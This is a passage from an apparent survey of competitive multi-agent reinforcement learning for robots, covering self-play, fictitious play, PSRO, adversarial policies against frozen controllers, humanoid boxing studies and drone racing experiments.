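The table also lacks a result for the ordinary SAC controller under attack, so we can't tell how much protection any of the robust methods added. RARL's attacked walker scored almost the same as SAC's undisturbed one, which could mean either that RARL made the controller robust or that the permitted forces were too weak to do much harm. Wu and colleagues limited the force in sensitive tasks, to 0.005 for the pole compared with 1 for the other robots. Each disturbance in the final test came from a newly trained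 network, but that network applied limited forces directly to the robot's body, whereas a second robot would have to move into position before it could interfere.

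## Simulation experiments with two competing bodies

Researchers study opponents with bodies of their own by training two simulated robots against each other, each with its own reward. The outcome depends heavily on which opponents each robot meets during training.

### Four games from 2017

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built four two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator. The players were either four-legged "ants" with 8 motorised joints or humanoids with 17. Newer systems have far more capable bodies, but the training problems these experiments exposed are still current.

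In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner receives 1000 for reaching the far side and -1000 for failing. The blocker receives -1000 if the runner gets through, 1000 if it stops the runner and is still standing at the end, and 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen. The last case makes the game not quite zero-sum. A blocker trained on these rewards may pass up a chance to stop the runner in order to stay on its feet, so it need not be the runner's worst opponent.

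Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The kicker gets 1000 for scoring and -1000 for missing. The defender gets -1000 if the kicker scores and 1000 for a save, plus 500 for touching the ball and 500 for still standing at the end. In sumo, a wrestler gets 1000 for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and the loser gets -1000. Both get -1000 for a draw, which discourages stalling. The fourth game, Run to Goal, is a race in which the players start face to face and must get past each other.

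These rewards arrive only at the end of a game, and an untrained humanoid falls over long before it could win by luck. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an exploration reward s(t) at every step, for simple skills such as standing or moving forward, and faded it out. If R is the reward for the result and T is the final step, the agent receives

r(t) = α s(t) at each step before T, and α s(T) + (1 − α) R at step T.

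The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 training rounds, or the first 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Each round uses about 410,000 simulated steps, so 500 rounds take about 205 million. For most of training, the agents receive only the reward for the result.

Fading the exploration reward mattered because agents that kept it learned to collect it instead of winning. The sumo wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. The kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, and the defender stayed upright without defending. Agents trained with the fading reward clearly beat those that kept it. They also learned tactics that the exploration reward did not describe. Blockers raised their arms, runners ducked underneath, and one sumo wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged.

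### Training against past opponents

When each player always trained against the other's latest version, one often became much stronger early on and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues instead drew each opponent at random from saved earlier versions. They compared four limits on how old these versions could be, then had the resulting sumo wrestlers fight one another. The table gives each wrestler's average win rate against the other three. Draws are common, so the rates in a column do not average 50%.

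| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best limit on how old opponents could be differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a useful opponent, while an untrained humanoid falls within a few steps, so its opponent learns little. The win rates are averages over many saved versions of each wrestler and do not show how much a second training run would have differed.

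Long training also produced policies that did well against their own training partner but poorly against opponents from runs with a different random seed. Training three policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three, produced a clearly stronger humanoid wrestler than training one policy alone. It made little difference for the ant, perhaps because ants behaved similarly in every run.

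Sumo training also helped an agent stay upright in simulated wind. At the weakest force tested, the sumo agent stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk without an opponent. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. The walker had never had to resist a push in training, so the comparison doesn't show that wrestling an opponent is better training than the disturbances used in robust training.

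### Why beating the latest opponent is not progress

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock, and each new version learns to beat the one before. The second version plays paper and the third plays scissors. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, yet the fourth plays rock again. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, every version has an exploitability of 1, because some opponent beats it in every game.

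A game is transitive if A always beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play produces ever stronger agents when a game is roughly transitive. When strategies form cycles, it is no longer clear whom an agent should learn to beat. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) treats real games as a combination of transitivity and cycles, in which each level of skill contains a group of strategies that can beat one another in cycles.

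Sumo plausibly has both differences in skill and cycles among tactics. Any wrestler that can stand beats one that cannot. Among competent wrestlers, a sidestep may beat a charge. If waiting in the centre of the ring beats the sidestep but loses to the charge, the three tactics form a cycle, and a rising win rate against the latest opponent may just mean that training is moving around the cycle without improving the policy overall.

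### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, breaks the cycle by having each player respond to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock, responds to its own history and switches moves whenever two are equally good will next play paper twice, then scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. The latest move is still completely predictable, but a player who picks one of the first n moves at random has an exploitability of exactly 1/n, which is 0.01 after 100 rounds. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to an equilibrium, and versions of this result allow for approximate best responses.

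Sampling past opponents, as in the sumo experiments, implements only half of fictitious play. The agent trains against a mix of past opponents, but the agent that competes is still a single recent version instead of an average of its versions.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) train two neural networks for each player. One learns a best response to the opponents by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate all the best responses the player has used so far, to approximate their average. In training, the player uses the best-response network in about one game in ten and the average network in the rest. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, this method approached an equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. The method also diverged when the imitation network learned only from recent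 behaviour, because the average then left out earlier responses.

Continuous actions make the imitation step harder. A poker player chooses from a short list, so a network can output a probability for each action. Suppose the runner in the one-step crossing game has gone to -1 half the time and to 1 half the time. A network trained to minimise squared error on those actions will output their mean, 0. The equilibrium blocker stands at either -0.5 or 0.5 and covers 0 from both positions, so a runner that used to pass half the time now never passes. The network has to represent separate options, as Kubíček and colleagues do with weighted bell curves.

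### Policy-space response oracles

Another solution is to keep the old policies separate. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each player has a pool of policies, which at first contains a single one. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
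2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy, and solve it for the probability of picking each one.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

If the pool starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so it gets all the probability, and the next policy added is scissors. With all three in the pool, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process stops.

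Rock-paper-scissors is the worst case because the pool must contain every possible policy. With continuous actions, there are infinitely many possible policies, and a pool can look balanced when it isn't. Suppose the runner's pool and the blocker's pool each contain only the positions -1 and 1. The game restricted to these pools has a value of 1/2, the same as the full game, but a runner who goes to 0 gets past this blocker every time. The blocker has to add positions until it finds exactly -0.5 and 0.5.

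PSRO becomes equivalent to older methods under certain rules for choosing the probabilities. Putting all the probability on the newest policy in the pool gives the cycle of best responses, and equal probabilities give fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that training only against the exact solution can leave a policy unprepared for situations that the solution never reaches, so they give every policy in the pool at least a small probability.

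They also measured how closely agents fit their training partners. In laser tag on a grid, they paired players from separate runs of the same training procedure and added up both players' points. Ordinary independent learners scored 34% less with a player from another run than with their own partner on the smallest map, and 72% less on the largest. For a faster, parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. This test doesn't measure how badly an opponent could beat either player.

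### Adapting between rounds

A policy trained with fictitious play or PSRO usually stays fixed once training ends, so it cannot learn during a match that its opponent always dodges left. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) argues that equilibria are so hard to find in games like sumo that fast adaptation is one of the few workable ways to handle a changing opponent.

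Their method trains an agent to learn quickly. Let L_i(θ) be the agent's average loss against version i of an opponent when its policy has parameters θ. After playing version i, the agent updates its policy to

φ = θ − a∇L_i(θ),

where a is a step size. Training chooses θ and a to make L_(i+1)(φ) small, which is the loss against the opponent's *next* version. The agent therefore learns a starting point from which a few gradient steps (three in the experiments) prepare it for where the opponent is heading. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

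The tests used RoboSumo, a sumo game for three kinds of many-legged robot. After each three-game round, the opponent was replaced by a more skilled version saved from later in its training. Each new version had 90 more games of self-play than the last, while the agent had only three games to adjust. In most cases, the meta-learning agents raised their win rate within about 100 games. The win rates of agents using other methods often fell as the opponent improved.

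The advantage of meta-learning disappeared with more data. Agents that continued ordinary training during the match could compete once they had more than 50 games per round, while the meta-learning agents did about equally well with three games or 90. Meta-learning also made training roughly ten times slower, and it depends on frequent rewards. During the tests, the agents still received rewards for moving toward the opponent and pushing it. A physical robot would have to measure these rewards for itself.

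### Inferring the opponent's strategy

An agent can also adapt without changing its parameters, by using memory to recognise the kind of opponent it faces. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested this with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. The network received its past rewards as input and kept its memory for as long as it faced the same opponent. In a tournament among 105 agents, recurrent networks did best overall, but keeping the memory between games brought no clear benefit. Agents with meta-learned updates had the highest skill ratings within each type of network and body.

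A runner can identify its opponent quickly when there are few possibilities. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to a blocker that always stands at 0.5 and one that tosses a coin each round to choose between -0.5 and 0.5. After five rounds with the blocker at 0.5, the odds are 32 to 1 that it always stands there. If the runner then goes to -1, it should pass almost every time, compared with half the time under the minimax policy.

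The deceptive blocker described earlier, which stands still and then steps across, would produce the same evidence, but the runner assigned that behaviour zero probability. To deceive the runner, the blocker has to let it pass in the early rounds, which is worthwhile if a later round decides the match. A blocker that knows the runner's learning rule can do even better if the rule is deterministic, because it can predict where the runner will go each time and stop every run.

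The runner can limit this risk by acting on its inference only some of the time. If it does so one time in five and tosses a coin otherwise, it passes 60% of the time against a blocker that never moves and at least 40% of the time against a perfect deceiver. Acting on the inference more often increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount.

Deception can also happen within a single movement. In Kick and Defend, the kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball, which fooled a defender that reacted to its motion. In the main RoboSumo tests, the opponent could not deceive the agent between rounds, because it followed a recorded course of improvement whatever the agent did. Both sides could adapt in the tournament, but nobody had trained the agents to mislead a learner. The results therefore support adaptation against improving opponents, but provide little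 evidence about opponents that try to mislead the agent.

### RoboStriker and the space of feasible motions

A modern humanoid robot has about 29 joints, and most combinations of joint commands make it fall. Two untrained humanoids learning to box therefore learn mainly about falling. *RoboStriker*, by Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats staying upright and winning as separate problems.

The team recorded professional boxers and produced about 30 minutes of motion data, including mirrored copies. They trained a controller to reproduce these motions on a simulated Unitree G1, then compressed its skills into a code of 32 numbers. A decoder turns each code and the robot's current posture into commands for all 29 joints. The boxing policy outputs only the code, so most of its possible outputs produce feasible movements. It trains first against a stationary opponent, then by fictitious self-play.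 A further reward encourages movements that resemble the recordings.

| RoboStriker's opponent | RoboStriker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Trained against randomly chosen past opponents | 68.52% |
| Trained against the latest opponent | 76.24% |
| Trained against one fixed opponent | 84.47% |
| Controls joints directly, with the human-motion reward | 92.50% |
| Trained only against a standing target | 95.38% |
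| Controls joints directly, without that reward | 100% |

Yin and colleagues call the method in the top row fictitious self-play, but it has no average network and resembles the earlier method of sampling past sumo opponents. It won 62% of its bouts against the policy trained on the latest opponent, whose tactics cycled during training. The choice of motion space mattered more than the choice of opponents. A 64-number code reproduced the recorded motions slightly more accurately than the 32-number code, but a policy using it won only 39% of its bouts against the 32-number version, probably because it had more options to search.

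The win rates come from 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts, so random error is small. An earlier version of the paper, by Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), gives the same percentages as averages over 20 bouts. That must be a loose description, since 20 bouts cannot produce a win rate of 68.52%. A bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground, so the win rates reflect balance as well as boxing skill.

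The earlier version also includes an argument that the method approaches an equilibrium. The argument assumes that each policy update is close to a best response, which the experiments do not measure. It also relies on an existence theorem that requires continuous payoffs, but it assumes only that payoffs are bounded, and a fall or a scoring punch makes the payoff jump. RoboStriker also trains its average network with squared error, which can average two opposite tactics into a useless one in between. The win rates are good evidence that RoboStriker beats these rivals, but not that it is hard to exploit.

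Two physical G1 robots exchanged punches while a motion-capture system gave each the other's position. Yin and colleagues describe the movements as stable but do not report the number of bouts, wins or falls.

In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a similar motion space on two hours of recorded combat. When they drew codes from it at random, the simulated humanoid stayed up for ten seconds in 99.8% of trials, compared with 10.2% for a standard compression method. Fighters could then learn from rewards for hits and knockdowns alone. When given extra rewards for facing and approaching the opponent, they collected those rewards by standing close together without throwing proper strikes, much as the 2017 wrestlers had collected their exploration reward. For the fighting itself, the paper provides only example simulations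 and no win rates.

### X-Box and four different bodies

*X-Box*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), replaces fictitious self-play with PSRO and trains one shared system for four humanoids: the Unitree G1, the Agibot X2 and A3, and the PNDbotics Adam Pro. The boxing policy chooses from 17 commands, including six punches, four dodges and four steps, instead of producing a continuous code. A shared motion controller carries out each command on whichever robot is in use, and the policy cannot interrupt a movement.

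The method ran for ten iterations and added one policy per player in each. The results table scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, averaged over the pairings of bodies. Before each bout, the system draws one policy from the final mixture and uses it for the whole bout. This keeps opposing styles separate, whereas RoboStriker's average network may blend them.

Liu and colleagues tested X-Box against RoboStriker and against a version of X-Box that had the same motion controller and amount of training but used fictitious self-play. Each test had 16,384 simulated bouts, divided equally among the 16 pairings of bodies.

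| Result for X-Box | Against RoboStriker | Against fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts won | 97.62% | 63.57% |
| Won because the opponent fell | 90.91% | 3.01% |
| Won because the opponent left the ring | 6.71% | 20.14% |
| Won on points | 0.01% | 40.43% |
| Pairings lost | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The 97.62% win rate mostly reflects how well the fighters kept their balance. RoboStriker was built for the G1 and does not support contests between different bodies, but this can't fully explain the result, because it also lost all 1,024 bouts in which both sides used a G1, nearly always by falling. X-Box's punches may be harder to withstand than those RoboStriker trained against, or RoboStriker may have coped badly with the new test conditions, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

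The 63.57% is the better measure of what PSRO adds, because that comparison changes only how tactics are learned. X-Box still lost when both sides used a G1, and it lost matches between a G1 and an X2 whichever body it controlled. Its new policies learn to beat the opponents' mixture on average over all bodies, so they can improve that average while losing particular pairings.

Liu and colleagues then ran 18 bouts with physical A3 and G1 robots, and no robot fell. That is encouraging, but even if one bout in ten normally ended in a fall, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none in 18. The robots also punched less than in simulation. The A3 running X-Box spent 29.5% of its time punching, down from 43.2%, and the G1 spent 21.5%, down from 45.0%. The robots' bodies often hid the tracking devices, and for safety a robot stood idle whenever it lost track of its position.

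Each robot also calculated the positions of its own fists and sent them to its opponent. A real opponent would not share this information, so a robot would have to detect incoming punches with its own sensors. The robots could not measure how hard they were hit, and Liu and colleagues compare how the robots spent their time instead of reporting who won. The tests show that the controller can keep two physical robots upright while they box, but not which policy boxes better on hardware.

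### What a win rate leaves open

Suppose ten players enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament, nine who always play rock and one who always plays paper. The paper player wins every match, but it would lose every game to a player who always plays scissors. A player who chose evenly at random would only break even and finish far behind the paper player, although no opponent can beat that policy on average. A win-rate table ranks policies by their results against the other entrants, so it gives no bound on how badly the winner could do against a different opponent.

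Running more bouts makes the win rate against each entrant more precise, but it does not account for an opponent that was never included. A table without cycles is not reassuring either. RoboStriker and its rivals rank consistently from strongest to weakest, even though one of them cycled during its own training.

Small poker games allow a direct comparison between match results and exploitability, because a computer can calculate the exact best response. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO earned more than fictitious self-play against a set of fixed opponents but ended up more exploitable. X-Box's lead over fictitious self-play was also measured in matches. To look for weaknesses in the winning policy, researchers would have to freeze it and train a new opponent against it, as *Adversarial Policies* did with the 2017 wrestlers, kickers and runners.

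## Tests that train a new opponent against a fixed controller

To find weaknesses that a tournament misses, researchers freeze a trained policy, called the victim, and train an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker's result gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

In sumo, for example, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, the value of the game is 1/2 because both wrestlers have the same body and follow the same rules. If an attacker wins 88% of its bouts, the victim scores at most 0.12 on average, so its exploitability is at least 0.38 out of a possible 0.5. In You Shall Not Pass, the two sides have different tasks and nobody knows the value. If an attacker stops the runner in 86% of games, the runner cannot guarantee itself more than a 14% chance of passing, but this result doesn't show how far the runner is from the best possible guarantee.

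### Attackers that win from the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against the wrestlers, runners and kickers from the 2017 games. These victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It used PPO and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It could play unlimited games against the victim but had no access to the victim's network. The team trained five attackers against each victim, kept the best, and tested it over 1,000 games.

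In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, and it did better than normal goalkeepers against most victims.

In the sumo task, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two humanoid victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than normal opponents did. The attacker did poorly against the four-legged ants.

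For comparison, Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so the kicker often fails even when the opponent isn't trying to defend.

The scoring differed slightly from that used in the victims' training. In the 2017 rules, a blocker that had fallen earned nothing for stopping the runner, and a match was a draw if a wrestler fell without being touched. Gleave and colleagues counted both cases as wins for the opponent. This gave attackers more reason to try tactics from the ground, but a runner that falls before the finish line fails under both sets of rules.

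### Blinding the victim

To find out why the runner fell, the team fixed the part of the runner's input that describes the blocker's position, so the blocker always appeared to be in a typical starting pose. The rest of the runner's policy stayed the same.

| Runner | Passes the normal blocker | Passes the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Blinded | 22% | 99% |

The attacker therefore barely obstructs the runner, which fails because of how it reacts to what it sees. Extra information would never hurt an ideal decision-maker, which could ignore it, but this runner would have done far better against the attacker if it had not seen it.

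Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the blinding test with stronger attackers. Blinding raised the share of games that the victim won or drew from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass and from 14% to 94% in Kick and Defend, but only from 53% to 67% in humanoid sumo. Confusion explains less of the result in sumo because an opponent that kneels firmly in the ring is a physical obstacle whether or not the victim can see it.

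*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) blinded the attacker instead. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1% when it could not see the runner, while that of an attacker trained by Gleave's method fell only from 56% to 48%. Much of that attacker's success therefore comes from a fixed routine that needs little information about the runner. The figures for Kick and Defend are less useful, because all five opponents have identical results before and after blinding, which suggests an error in the table.

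### Unusual activations and larger bodies

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the outputs of two layers of 64 units in the victims' networks at each time step, then fitted a statistical model to the patterns that occurred against a normal opponent. Under this model, the attacker produced the least likely patterns. However, opponents that moved at random produced patterns almost as unlikely and still lost nearly every game in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activity is therefore a sign of the attack, but it isn't enough to make the victim fail.

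The team suspected that a victim is easier to attack when it observes more numbers that the opponent controls. A humanoid wrestler observes 24 numbers for the position of its opponent's joints and an ant observes 15, and the attack worked much better on humanoids. But an ant is also harder to topple because it stands on four legs, so it may stay up after mistakes that would make a humanoid fall. A cleaner test would keep the body the same and vary only how much of the opponent the victim observes.

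### Self-play, networks or missing experience

If the runner and the normal blocker had formed a saddle point, no other blocker could have stopped the runner in more than 47% of games. The attacker stopped it in 86%, so self-play had not reached an equilibrium. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), a shorter account of the work, Gleave suggests that self-play may have failed because it assumes a transitive game. The blinding results contain a cycle of four policies: the attacker beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the attacker.

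A more specific explanation is that the runner had little chance to learn how to react to a blocker writhing on the ground, because the blockers it met in self-play were mostly trying to stay on their feet. A randomly moving humanoid also ends up on the ground but almost never wins, so unfamiliarity alone did not defeat the runner. The attacker had to search for the particular unfamiliar positions that made the runner fall.

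The network is also part of the problem, because an irrelevant input disrupted a skill it had already learned. But when Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million steps against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. The retraining changed the opponents but not the network's design, so it is the best evidence that missing experience was the immediate cause. The runner lacked that experience because each side in self-play met only past versions of its partner. Superhuman Go programs have since lost to attackers trained in much the same way, so the weakness is not limited to small networks or simulated bodies.

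### Stronger attackers against the same victims

Researchers later found more weaknesses in the 2017 policies using new methods. Guo and colleagues trained the attacker to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game, this is equivalent to maximising the attacker's own reward. But both sumo wrestlers lose points for a draw, so an attacker trained only on its own reward may miss ways to lower the victim's. The method requires access to the victim's reward during training.

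Bui and colleagues kept that objective and added a second network that learns to imitate the victim by predicting its next action. The attacker receives this prediction as an extra input. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to play well against the attacker. The table gives the share of 1,000 games that each opponent won against the original victims, and it reports the better of the two imitation methods.

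| Game | Normal opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% |
| Sumo, ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

Gleave's method probably scored lower in humanoid sumo because of the original rule on untouched falls, since its attacker drew another 39% of its bouts. The difference in You Shall Not Pass, 56% here against 86% in the original experiment, is harder to explain, though training varies from run to run and the original figure came from the best of five attackers.

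The results for ants depend on the same rule. Guo and colleagues' attacker learned to jump out of the ring before the victim touched it, which counts as a draw, and it avoided losing in about 88% of bouts. It exploited the rules and found no fault in how the victim wrestles, but a designer who read only the combined rate of wins and draws could think it had.

### Retraining and its limits

The simplest defence is to continue training the victim against its attacker. A runner trained further against only the attacker could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues therefore trained another runner against a mix of both opponents. This runner resisted the attacker about as well as the first, but the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

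The researchers then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner, but they used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping it. Tripping is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, so retraining may have removed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to a more ordinary tactic.

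Guo and colleagues tested whether retraining against one attacker protects against another. Victims retrained against Gleave's attacker won or drew 86% of games against the stronger attacker in You Shall Not Pass, but only 35% in Kick and Defend. Victims retrained against the stronger attacker won or drew 93% and 68%. These figures probably overstate the protection, because both attackers had learned to beat the original victims and had no chance to adapt to the retrained ones.

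In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) train the victim and attacker together but let the attacker learn much faster. The same difference in learning speed keeps training against a disturbance stable. For games with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the average exploitability of the victims produced during training approaches the lowest possible level. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required.

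The guarantee requires very slow learning. In the proof, halving the remaining error means dividing the attacker's learning rate by 16 and the victim's by 256. The proof also assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, which a neural network for continuous control does not do.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested the idea in RoboSumo, the game with many-legged wrestlers. After training, they froze each victim and used PPO to train a new attacker against it. Attackers scored lower against victims from two-speed training than against victims from self-play, fictitious play or single-speed adversarial training. Training a new attacker against each victim is a better test than replaying an old one. But they used PPO for every attacker, and the imitation results show how much a change of method can matter.

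The same paper studies attackers with only partial control of the opponent. At each step, the attacker chooses the opponent's action with probability ε, and otherwise the opponent follows its normal policy. An attacker with ε = 0.2 won as often as the full-control attacker chosen for comparison, but the victim's observations stayed much closer to normal. A monitor that looks for strange positions could therefore miss some successful attacks. The paper also bounds the victim's loss by 2ε/(1 − γ)², for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, this bound exceeds the largest possible return once ε is above 0.005, so it gives no useful guarantee in long games.

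### Attacks on newer legged and humanoid controllers

Researchers have since applied the same test to controllers that run on real robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was simple and walked without cameras. Four standard tests, which pushed the simulated robot in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. An attacker limited to the same force, 100 newtons along each of two axes, made it fall every time.

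The second controller had helped a team win a contest for robots in underground environments. Here the attacker could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. None of these attacks worked alone, but any two together made the simulated robot fall. The researchers then tried false commands and orientation errors together on the physical robot. As in simulation, it lost its balance when the errors could reach 3 degrees but not when they were limited to 2. Errors of nearly 3 degrees also occurred naturally when the robot walked indoors on flat ground.

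Shi and colleagues retrained this controller with the attacker active in 5% of cases. New attackers then failed, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the retrained controller tracked its speed commands about as well as before. Gleave and colleagues had less success with their runner. However, Shi's attackers could make only limited changes to forces, commands and sensor readings, whereas the blocker could use its whole body to invent new tactics.

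Zhang and colleagues report a similar contrast for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Controllers trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances and in none under a trained attacker. Controllers trained against selective attacks succeeded in 97.4% of trials under random disturbances and 95.7% under a trained attacker. The paper does not state whether the 95.7% figure comes from a new attacker trained against the finished controller. If not, the result may show only that the controllers resist attacks like those they were trained against.

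Recent boxing studies suggest that a physical opponent can win despite landing far fewer punches. *HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated league of six frozen G1 policies. One of them, RoboStriker, landed 337 scored punches and took 29 over 50 bouts, but lost 22 of those bouts. One HoloBoxing policy beat it in four bouts out of ten, although RoboStriker landed 85 punches to its opponent's four. RoboStriker also fell in 91% of its bouts in the X-Box tests by Liu and colleagues.

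These results don't measure RoboStriker's exploitability, because neither opponent had trained to beat it and unfamiliar test conditions may have contributed to its falls. Training an attacker against the frozen policy would measure exploitability and also test Yin and colleagues' equilibrium argument.

Training such an attacker may take little compute. Ma and colleagues trained a boxing policy in about seven minutes on one graphics card by reusing an existing motion controller. In the last stage, which took less than five minutes, the policy practised against a frozen copy of its earlier self. Replacing that copy with a rival's policy would turn the procedure into an attack, although a strong attacker might need longer to train.

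### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with its particular training budget and permitted actions, found no weakness. This can be poor evidence that the victim is robust. In humanoid sumo, Gleave's method won only 22% of bouts, but the imitation method won 73% against the same victims.

Repeating a random test many times does not show that a controller can withstand a trained attacker. If 1,000 random pushes cause no falls, the chance of a fall from another such push is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not cover pushes chosen by an attacker, and the one that Shi and colleagues trained succeeded every time. People can miss the same weakness. The team invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock over the simple controller in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and alter its commands. Only three succeeded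 in the five minutes they each had, and the fastest of them took 4 seconds on average. An attacker with similar limits on what it could see and how quickly it could act took 1.4 seconds.

The attacker's reward can also determine the outcome. When Shi and colleagues reversed the sign of the controller's reward, the attacker learned to make the robot follow its speed commands badly, but the robot did not fall. An attacker rewarded mainly for causing a fall did make it fall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the reversed reward against another simulated four-legged robot, to avoid designing a separate one by hand. A robot that stays on its feet in that test may do so only because the attacker's reward did not lead it to cause falls.

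A failed attack is more informative if the same method has already found a known weakness. An experiment by Shi and colleagues serves as such a check. They trained an attacker that could push the robot toward only one side, then retrained the controller to resist it. A new attacker, free to push either way, made the robot fall by pushing mostly toward the side that the retraining had left out. This shows that the method can find a push direction missing from training, which is a much simpler weakness than a runner's reaction to an opponent on the ground.

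## Races and matches on physical machines

An attacker in a simulator can play millions of games against a frozen policy, but only under the physics programmed into the simulator. Races and matches on physical machines also involve sensor delays, turbulent air and opponents whose behaviour nobody programmed. They are slow and can destroy the equipment, so most studies report only a handful.

### Two drones that earn points by winning

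Racing drones usually train alone, with a standard reward at every step for getting closer to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) dropped this progress reward and trained two drones against each other in simulation, rewarding them mainly for being ahead.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
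| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
| Crash that ends the race | -2 |
| Lesser contact, per time step | -0.1 |

Another penalty discourages rapid rotation. The drone behind still earns points at each gate, so the game is not zero-sum, but on a six-gate track, before penalties, leading for a whole lap earns 110 points and following earns 30. Each policy receives its own drone's motion, the positions of the next two gates, and the rival's position and velocity. The team trained the two policies at the same time and kept the one that had earned more reward.

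Pasumarti and colleagues compared this policy with three alternatives. Two trained alone, one with the progress reward and the other with the rewards for gates and laps. The third trained against a rival and was rewarded for progress and overtaking. In simulation, every pair of policies raced 50 times on each of four courses: a figure-eight track and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. The policy trained to win won 547 of its 600 races (91.17%).

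Some of those wins were easy because two of the opposing policies struggled with obstacles. The obstacles forced drones to fly away from a gate before reaching it, which the progress reward penalises. A policy trained alone on that reward never completed a lap with obstacles, and adding a rival and an overtaking reward did not solve the problem. These two policies were the opponents in 200 of the 600 races. Even assuming the policy trained to win won all 200, it still won 87% of the other 400. Without obstacles, it beat the solo progress policy in all 50 races on the figure-eight track and in 42 of 50 on the complex one. Its win rate fell to 62% and 66% against the other two alternatives on the figure-eight track, often because the rival hit it or flew erratically.

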